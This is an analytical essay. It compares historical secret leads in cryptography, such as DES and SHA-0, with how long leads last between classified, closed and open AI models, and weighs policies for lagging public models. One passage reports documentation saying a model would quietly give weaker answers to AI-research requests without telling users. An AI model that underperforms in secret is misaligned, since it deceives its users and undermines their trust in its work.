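Open researchers worked out differential cryptanalysis in stages. In 1988 Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* then showed how to break DES with eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer, and with 15 rounds faster than by trying every key. Against the full 16 rounds, the attack was no faster than trying every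 key.

So the secret lasted about 16 years, or 14 if den Boer's partial version counts. The NSA may have known the technique before IBM did, which would make its lead longer. In 1993 the Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needs only about 9 trillion messages, and the attacker doesn't have to choose them. DES resists this attack less well, which suggests IBM's designers had not fully anticipated it. It is unknown whether the NSA had.

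### The flaw in the first SHA, 1994 to 1998

The Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), which the NSA designed, reduces a file of any length to a 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures use these fingerprints, so an attacker who can make two files with the same fingerprint, called a collision, could get someone to sign one and then substitute the other. Finding a collision by trying files at random would take about 2^80 attempts.

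The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted SHA as a federal standard in May 1993. In April 1994 it announced that government mathematicians had discovered a "minor flaw". NIST's *Proposed Revision of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 180, Secure Hash Standard* (1994), issued that July, described the standard as less secure than people had thought. Officials published the repair without explaining the flaw. The new version, SHA-1, differed by one added shift of bits (Federal Register, 1995).

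In 1998 Chabaud and Joux's *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* showed why the shift mattered. SHA-0, their name for the original, stretches each block of the file from 16 words of 32 bits to 80 words without mixing the 32 bit positions with one another. An attacker can therefore study a single position, which has only 65,536 possible inputs, and search all of them for changes that cancel out later. Chabaud and Joux found 128 that met their first conditions and used one to design an attack that takes about 2 to the power 61 attempts, roughly half a million times less work than trying files at random. The added shift mixes the positions, and their method did no better than random attempts against SHA-1.

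This is good evidence that the NSA had found something similar, though it has never published its own attack. The Chinese mathematician Xiaoyun Wang had found a comparable attack on the original in 1997. Wang, Chabaud and Joux did not need a leak, but the government had already revealed that there was a flaw and, by publishing the repair, roughly where it was. Chabaud and Joux also worked for a French military electronics centre, so they were open researchers only in that they published. Nobody produced a collision until August 2004, when Joux announced one that had taken about 80,000 hours of processor time.

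### What the dates add up to

| Discovery | Known in secret | Published openly | Catch-up time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6.4 years |
| The method now called RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Williamson's simpler key exchange | August 1976 at the latest | November 1976 | 3 months or more |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 at the latest | 1990 | about 16 years |
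| An attack on the first SHA | April 1994 at the latest | 1998 | about 4 years |

The three months almost certainly understate Williamson's lead, because Ellis says he wrote the idea up long after he had it.

These cases are a small and biased sample. A lead can appear in the table only if it has ended and someone has admitted to it. If the NSA has known since 1985 how to break a cipher that everyone else trusts, nobody outside can count that lead. The average for all secret leads could therefore be much longer. The table may also overstate the average, since an agency that learned something from an open journal has little reason to announce it.

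DES and SHA also show that a government can share the benefits of what it knows while keeping the knowledge secret. Banks had a cipher that resisted an attack they had never heard of, and users of SHA-1 had a repair that nobody had explained to them. An agency with a secret AI model could similarly use it to repair widely used software and release only the repairs. But people would have to take the repairs on trust, and Coppersmith was still trying to dispel suspicion about DES twenty years after his team designed it.

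### Weakened ciphers for the public

The government also made some public encryption weaker on purpose. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to persuade IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. So the NSA wanted DES to have no shortcuts for breaking it but a fairly short key, which gave an advantage to whoever had the most computers. That advantage lasted about twenty years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

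Export rules led to an even weaker version. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and in the 1990s companies could easily get permission to sell software abroad only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. Netscape therefore sold one web browser to Americans and a weaker one to foreigners. The foreign one used the same cipher with a 128-bit key but sent 88 of its bits unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only the other 40.

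In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered the key to one such session in about eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines that his employers already owned. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Neither had to discover anything new about the cipher. By then foreign companies were selling stronger products, and the United States relaxed its rules in January 2000.

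The weak versions remained in use after the export rules ended. The rules had also limited exported software to short 512-bit RSA keys, and in March 2015 researchers found that many websites, including the NSA's public site, still accepted them. An attacker on the network could trick some browsers into using one of these keys and then break it with about $100 of rented computing. Americans with full-strength browsers were vulnerable because their software still contained code that companies had written for foreigners.

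The U.S. government tried offering the public a secret cipher called Skipjack, which used an 80-bit key. In April 1993 the White House announced that telephone makers could use the Clipper chip, which contained Skipjack, if the government could keep a copy of each chip's key for wiretaps. The government kept the cipher secret and inside a chip to stop anyone from building compatible devices whose keys it didn't hold. The NSA let a small panel of outside experts inspect Skipjack, and they found no shortcut for breaking it.

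The Clipper chip, which few people bought, had a weakness in its wiretap system rather than its cipher. Each chip sent a block of data with a 16-bit check value to prove that a wiretap would work. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed the check, which takes about 65,000 attempts. The user could then encrypt messages with the government's strong cipher, and the police could not use the block to read them.

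The NSA designed the Skipjack cipher in secret and declassified it in June 1998 so that companies could put it into software. Outside researchers Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Shamir found attacks on shortened versions almost at once, and within a year they had published one on 31 of its 32 rounds. Nobody has published an attack on all 32 that is faster than trying every key, so the NSA either judged the safety margin very exactly or was lucky.

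### Published ciphers for classified information

NIST held an open competition to replace DES. Cryptographers from several countries submitted 15 ciphers and spent about three years attacking one another's work. The winner, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001.

In June 2003 the American committee that sets rules for national security systems approved AES, a public design from abroad, for classified information. Secret information could use any AES key length, while Top Secret required 192 or 256 bits. The NSA had to review each product that used AES to protect classified information. In February 2005 the NSA introduced Suite B, a set of algorithms that included AES, newer public-key methods based on elliptic curves, and successors to SHA-1 with longer outputs. It kept a separate set, Suite A, for a small share of especially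 sensitive information.

Adopting AES to protect American secrets is better evidence of the NSA's confidence in it than a public endorsement would have been. The NSA may secretly be able to break the cipher, but then it would have to bet that no rival would find the same method while those secrets depended on AES.

In August 2015 the agency announced that it would replace Suite B because quantum computers could quickly split large numbers into primes and so break RSA. The successor is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite. Its second version, from 2022, uses public-key methods that should resist quantum computers, which NIST chose through another open competition. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that new purchases for national security systems must comply with this version from 1 January 2027.

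The government now also protects secrets with ordinary commercial products. Under an NSA programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified, an agency uses products from the NSA's approved list to put one layer of encryption inside another. An official's laptop might send its traffic through one company's encrypted connection inside a second company's, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the message. Each agency must follow the NSA's designs and register its system, but this can be much quicker than waiting years for a specially built device.

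### What Type 1 devices still add

The armed forces still buy Type 1 equipment. The NSA checks how each device is built, including whether it leaks information through stray radio signals and whether it erases its keys when opened. It also controls how keys are made and delivered, which protects messages at least as much as a secret algorithm does, because a badly chosen or stolen key defeats any cipher. Custodians record who holds each device and must report any that go missing.

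These protections still work when the enemy knows the algorithm, and nobody can rediscover and publish them. The AI equivalent would be a commercial model running on the government's own machines, with a log of everyone who queries it.

### The statement of December 2026

In each earlier case the government, or a company working with it, learned something first and the public caught up later. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported a case in which companies informed the government. Their joint statement said that American developers of frontier models had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the three agencies judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". They did not name the companies or the ciphers.

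The NSA's own warning was more urgent. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the agency as calling the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods and to isolate equipment they couldn't repair at once. Both statements can be right, because adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. A code-breaking method that becomes practical in ten years still threatens a secret that has to last for thirty.

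Two days earlier Anthropic had published a finding by an unreleased version of Claude about lattices, the grid-like mathematical structures behind two of the new quantum-resistant standards. The company said it was now less confident in their long-term security but that today's systems were safe. Outside cryptographers agreed that today's systems were safe. According to Free Press Journal, Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said Anthropic had found no improved attack on the standards, and Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said running the algorithm would take unrealistic computing resources.

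Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the agencies meant this research. The NSA referred to several companies, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. If there are other findings, a few companies and officials now share a secret lead. The NSA may already have known some of these findings, but it would have no reason to say so.

### Comparing cryptography with AI

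Clifford Cocks needed a page of algebra to devise an early form of RSA encryption, whereas matching a frontier AI model takes a very expensive data centre. A secret lead in AI should therefore last longer against academics. But rival companies have data centres of their own, and they can hire one another's staff and train on the outputs of one another's models. So far they have caught up in months.

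Leads may also have lasted longer when outsiders didn't know there was anything to find. Outsiders took about 16 years to find an attack that nobody had mentioned, and four to find one after the government admitted to a flaw. Public-key encryption fits this pattern less well, since GCHQ said nothing and open researchers still discovered it in three to six years. But if announcements do speed up rivals, a top tier with public test scores, as with Mythos, should keep its lead for less time than one that nobody knows about.

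The government's leads also depended on the fact that very few mathematicians outside the agencies worked on codes in the 1970s. The field grew as banks and computer networks needed it. If AI models can now find cryptographic weaknesses, a rival with a comparable model can search for the same ones without waiting for a new generation of experts. Others could then discover the NSA's secret attacks much sooner than the old cases suggest, even if the model that found them stays inside the agency.

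## How long an AI lead lasts and whether the gap can be held

Some secret leads in cryptography lasted for years, and the American cap on the resolution of satellite images of Israel stayed in place for about eight years after foreign sellers had passed it. Leads in AI last months, so if an official misjudged one by a few months, the error would be a large share of the lead. It therefore helps to work out the effects of a lead of a given length.

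### A lag on its own

Testers often measure a model's ability by task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the kind of task the model gets right about half the time. If the top tier's task length doubles every *d* months, and the public tier always matches the top tier from *L* months earlier, then the top tier's task length is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the public tier's.

The doubling time isn't settled. In August 2025, AI Frontiers cited METR's estimate of about seven months, but progress has been faster since, so the table also gives the result for four months. The last column uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests. The column assumes that the best score rises by 15 points a year, which is close to the recent pace.

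| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 7 months | Gap on Epoch's index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 1.2 | 1.1 | about 1.2 points |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 | 7.5 points |
| 1 year | 8 | 3.3 | 15 points |

For scale, about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months later.

If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, the 30-day review in the June order makes little difference to customers. When the top tier can handle a 16-hour task, the public tier can handle one of about 13.5 hours. With a six-month lag, the public tier would manage only 5.7 hours. A year later, the top tier would be at 128 hours and the public tier at 45. A fixed lag therefore keeps the ratio between the tiers constant, but the range of task lengths that only the top tier can handle keeps growing, in this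 case from about 10 hours to 83.

If the concern is one particular kind of attack, only the lag matters, because in either year the public tier becomes capable of that attack six months after the top tier does.

### Outsiders who ignore the rule

Suppose developers outside the arrangement, such as Chinese companies that publish their weights, match any top-tier capability after four months. The government starts a six-month lag in January, so until July American companies may sell nothing better than January's models. The open models reach January's level in May and then pass it. From July on, they stay two months ahead of the public tier and can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long.

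Anyone willing to use a Chinese model is then four months behind the top tier, while the companies that obey the rule and the customers who stay with them are six months behind. In general, the public's distance from the top tier is the lag or the catch-up time, whichever is shorter. Extending the lag beyond the catch-up time hides nothing more and costs American companies sales.

However, the catch-up time may depend on the lag. Outsiders who work independently need four months regardless of the lag. Outsiders who learn everything from models on sale can't start until those models go on sale, so with a six-month lag they would be ten months behind the top tier. The case for a long lag depends on where real companies fall between these two extremes.

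The newsletter writer scaling01 distinguishes two meanings of the time gap between leading and following AI developers in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* One is how long ago the leaders reached the followers' current level, which testers can measure. The other is how long the followers will need to reach the leaders' current level, which has to be forecast. The two are equal only if everyone keeps up a steady pace. A government deciding how far the models on sale should lag behind the classified ones needs the forecast, but nearly all published figures are measurements of the past.

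### What the measurements show

Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models in early 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and looked for the last date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Its earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

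"Not clearly better" is a generous standard for open models. Epoch repeatedly resampled its test results to measure the uncertainty in the scores, and counted an open model as level if it won in at least 5 per cent of the samples. If the open model had needed the higher score, the gap would have been six months. The average score difference was 8 points, which is also about six months at 15 points a year, so six months is probably the safer figure for anyone planning a lag.

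Epoch gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Epoch also can't score models that have too few public results, which leaves out many that companies keep to themselves. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares private and public tests and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post has little data, and some testers may have accessed the open models through hosting companies that run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

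*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in July 2026, looks only at hacking. It puts the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and says it probably understated the open models' abilities slightly by not tuning its setup to them.

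CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, scores models with a method also used for student exams, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. In April CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest, scoring 97 per cent against 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made the Chinese model look worse.

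DeepSeek's own choice of tests gave a much more flattering result. For this one model, the measured lag ranges from two months to eight:

| Tests | Closest American match for V4 Pro | Months behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| UK AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI's longer simulated attacks | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
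| CAISI's nine tests | GPT-5 | about 8 |

In July, Kimi K3 cast doubt on some estimates of the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of six to twelve months, and that K3 then beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's web page-building tests. But K3 was well behind on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives it 32 per cent on a test of attacking browser code, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 and an average of about 76 for the leading American models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 had dropped from third to ninth in one general ranking by mid-September. American companies had released stronger models in the meantime.

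The autumn estimates differ even more. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3 per cent in early October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent was the difference between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single leaderboard. A percentage of a score doesn't convert into months, and two models can be nearly level on an easy test while one is far more capable, as V4 Pro's mathematics result shows. Eleven days later, Epoch AI published a hacking comparison, listed in its *Open-weight models*, in which the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier.

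At the end of November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that China's lag could grow to nine months, but did not name who made the estimate. It uses a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which the best American model had 65 points and the best Chinese one 47. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the June scores as 60 and 51. The firm changed its tests in between, so these scores don't show that the gap doubled.

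Leaders have sometimes jumped ahead by much more than the averages suggest. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a set of unusual machine-learning problems, finds that open models needed more than a year to match GPT-4. In September 2024, OpenAI showed a new kind of model, trained to reason at length before answering. The first capable open equivalent came four months later and did not fully catch up. Britain's institute warns that although GLM-5.2 matched the models of February 2026, this doesn't show how long open models will need to match the much larger jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April.

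### Models that nobody can buy yet

All these comparisons measure from a model's public release, but the company's staff may have used it for months by then. According to AI Frontiers, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad and was still months from release. The proofs that unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models produced in 2026 suggest that internal models are still well ahead of released ones in mathematics.

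A proof is hard to convert into a lead in months, because a rival might need a year to match it or might already have done so in private. For general ability, the best available figure is the America First Policy Institute's unexplained estimate that internal models were about two months ahead of released ones in early 2026. If that is right, and an open model matches a closed one four to six months after the closed one's release, it does so six to eight months after the company first used the closed model.

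That total applies to an ordinary criminal, who has to wait until a model is released for download. It overstates the lead over a foreign government, which might also have access to a Chinese company's unreleased models. If those are also two months ahead of the company's public ones, the two delays cancel out and the lead is again four to six months.

### What narrows the gap

Distillation narrows the gap, though people disagree about how much. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies called this the "critical core" of the companies' strategy, according to SecureWorld's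 *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Yusuf Mahmood said in written testimony to the House committee on China that distillation gives the companies near-frontier models without the cost of innovation.

Helen Toner was more cautious in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), calling distillation unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese companies keep up. Distillation supplies training data that lets a developer speed up or skip some stages, but it can't copy a whole model. She testified in April, five months before the agencies' warning, and the agencies may have evidence that she did not. But they also wanted American companies to defend themselves, which gave them a reason to describe the threat strongly.

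Copying can start as soon as a model goes on sale. Anthropic released a new model while it was watching the Chinese company MiniMax distil its earlier ones. Within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Competitors can't distil a model that is kept secret. The measured catch-up times may therefore understate how long a secret lead would last, because they come from a period when Chinese developers could query most American models soon after release.

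That effect is limited because outsiders could still copy the public tier, and some rivals have little need to copy. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and UK AISI counts both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Unless a lag applied to every American developer at once, the first company's lead might last only weeks.

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, also passes on only the abilities that those outputs show. A filter that refuses hacking requests leaves copiers with few examples of hacking to train on. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results on hacking.

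Published research and people who change jobs also narrow the gap. Toner notes that the most valuable methods often fit into a few sentences, which researchers take from one employer to the next. Classifying only the weights would not stop methods from spreading in either way. If a government classified the methods too, its researchers could keep reading others' papers while publishing nothing, which would help them stay ahead. But some of the foreign researchers who lost access would presumably take their experience to rivals.

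Stealing the weights would close the gap at once. Toner says the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it awkward but not impossible to steal. The thief would fall behind again as the owner trained the next model, unless the stolen one sped up the thief's own research. Smaller thefts shorten the time needed to catch up but don't close the gap. Shortly before Toner testified, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading American companies.

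Falling training costs guarantee that outsiders will eventually reach any fixed level of ability, but not that they will get closer to the leader, who can also use cheaper methods to train a better model with the same budget. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model, from December 2025, with about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. V3.2 scores 146 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for the first GPT-4. That fits Toner's point about the falling cost of any fixed ability, as does Epoch's 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier of a year earlier or less. Some of the saving may also come from distillation, because a company that trains its model on another model's answers avoids part of the cost. Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone.

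Lost revenue slows the leader and narrows the gap, because sales of the public tier help pay for the next top-tier model. If the public tier lags the classified one by a month or two, the leader probably loses little revenue. If the lag is longer than competitors need to catch up, it would lose much more, because customers could then get a better model elsewhere, often for less. One run of UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Congress could replace the lost revenue, as Aschenbrenner expects, but it would have to do so every year.

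### What widens the gap

Limits on chips widen the gap. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese companies partly made up for their chip shortage by renting computers in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware, relying on other outlets, reports that the Commerce Department has now tightened the rules for those rentals and that Z.ai has delayed releases as a result. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, but Huawei's next chip would answer users' requests at about a twenty-fifth of the speed of Nvidia's newest.

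Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst drew the opposite conclusion in October, saying that Chinese gains cast doubt on whether chip controls work. The two views may be compatible. Developers plan their computing many months ahead, so a rule from the autumn of 2026 would have more effect on the models of 2027 than on one released in September. The rental rules also took effect at about the same time as stronger defences against distillation, so if the lag does grow to nine months, it will be hard to tell which caused it.

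Using the strongest models for AI research could widen the gap more than anything else. If a secret model helps its owner build the next one faster, the owner pulls further ahead each time, while outsiders have only weaker models to help them.

Companies can add to this effect by weakening only the public version's ability to help develop frontier models. Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5 said that the model would recognise requests for this kind of help and answer them less effectively without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* how Anthropic apologised after protests and promised to make the limit visible. He wanted the company to drop the limit altogether.

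This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of faster research. The top tier starts at 16-hour tasks, the open models are four months behind, and the public tier lags by six months. Until now everyone's task length has doubled every four months, but from today the top tier's doubles every three.

| | Today | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top tier | 16 hours | 256 hours |
| Best open model | 8 hours | 64 hours |
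| Public tier | 5.7 hours | 64 hours |

The top tier was twice as good as the open models and is now four times as good. Testers looking back would say that the open models are six months behind, since the top tier reached their current level of 64 hours six months ago. But the open models need two more doublings, or eight months, to reach the top tier's current 256 hours. The open models began the year ahead of the public tier and ended it level. Officials had not changed the public tier's lag behind the top tier, but it went from too long for American companies to match the open models to just short enough.

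A six-month lag now leaves a larger gap than it used to. To keep the top tier at 2.8 times the public tier, a government would have to cut the lag to four and a half months.

### Why the lag needs constant adjustment

The gap between the top tier and outsiders holds steady only if both improve at the same rate, and no rule makes that happen. It narrows if outsiders improve faster or the leader slows down. Anthropic's six-week delay to pre-training would use up more than a third of a four-month lead if its rivals kept going.

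In 2025, an official using UK AISI's hacking figures to set the lag between classified models and those on sale might have picked eight months, the middle of the institute's range. By June 2026, open models were four to seven months behind in the institute's tests, so American customers would have had a worse model than anyone could download for up to four months at a time. If the official had then cut the lag to four months, Epoch's October figure of six to seven months would have made that look too short. Some of the change probably comes from differences between the tests, but the official would have had to decide without knowing how much.

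The figures also come too late to give defenders a head start on an open model, because a tester can measure its lag only after its developer releases it.

### A date, a threshold or a foreign equivalent

A date-based rule is the easiest to run, but the right number of months changes, and a government may be slow to revise it, as happened with the US limit on the resolution of satellite images of Israel. An automatic expiry would help if officials had to justify any extension with recent measurements.

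A fixed capability threshold goes out of date quickly. Suppose the government had restricted every model that could complete UK AISI's 32-step network attack, which takes a human expert about 20 hours. By July, four closed models on general sale had completed it at least once, and so had Kimi K3, a Chinese model that is free to download. Every later American model of similar strength would still have needed approval. A threshold based on turning published security fixes into working attacks would also be obsolete. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, for about $1,000 each.

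A restriction threshold that rises with the best models delays each model's release for about as long as it takes companies to produce a stronger one. If a stronger model comes out every four months, each model stays restricted for about four months. A company that wanted its current model released sooner would have a reason to finish the next one faster.

Under a foreign-availability rule, the restriction ends automatically when foreign developers catch up, so American companies would not have to sell something worse than a foreign model for long. Testing foreign models need not take years. The British and American institutes published their first assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its launch, before the planned date for releasing its weights.

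The test would still be easy to dispute, since V4 Pro was two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on CAISI's. Choosing the tests in advance, as CAISI did, would leave less to dispute.

The worst fault of a foreign availability rule is that if the restriction ends when a foreign equivalent appears, a hospital that was not a trusted partner gets the tool at the same time as its attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. To give such organisations a head start, officials would have to lift the restriction before the foreign model arrives, so they would still need a forecast. A workable version might set a maximum of three or four months and end the restriction early if an equivalent appears abroad. That would protect defenders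 for a while, but it would not keep the gap at any chosen size.

### Whether rivals would accept a widening lead

Chinese companies have already worked around limits on their access to AI models and chips. Anthropic doesn't sell its models in China, so they bought access through resellers, and they rented chips abroad that they couldn't import. A wider gap would give others more reason to try to close it. Workarounds like these would be more worthwhile, and a thief would gain more by stealing a secret model that was further ahead of the public ones.

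Secrecy also makes it harder for a rival to judge how far behind it is. When the best models are on sale, a foreign government can test them and see that it is, say, six months behind. If those models were classified, it would have to guess, and a cautious general would probably overestimate the gap. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told The Korea Times that the gap between American and Chinese models is "narrow and fragile". A Chinese official who believed that would have reason to wait for China to catch up, which it usually does within a year.

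If a lead grew because AI sped up AI research, waiting would make the rival's position worse. The rival would have the most reason to act early, by stealing the model, sabotaging the data centres that run it, or offering a deal while it still had something to bargain with. The measured leads of 2026 stayed within months, so no government has had to choose in public between acting early and waiting. A secret project that widened its lead could force that choice on a rival without realising it.
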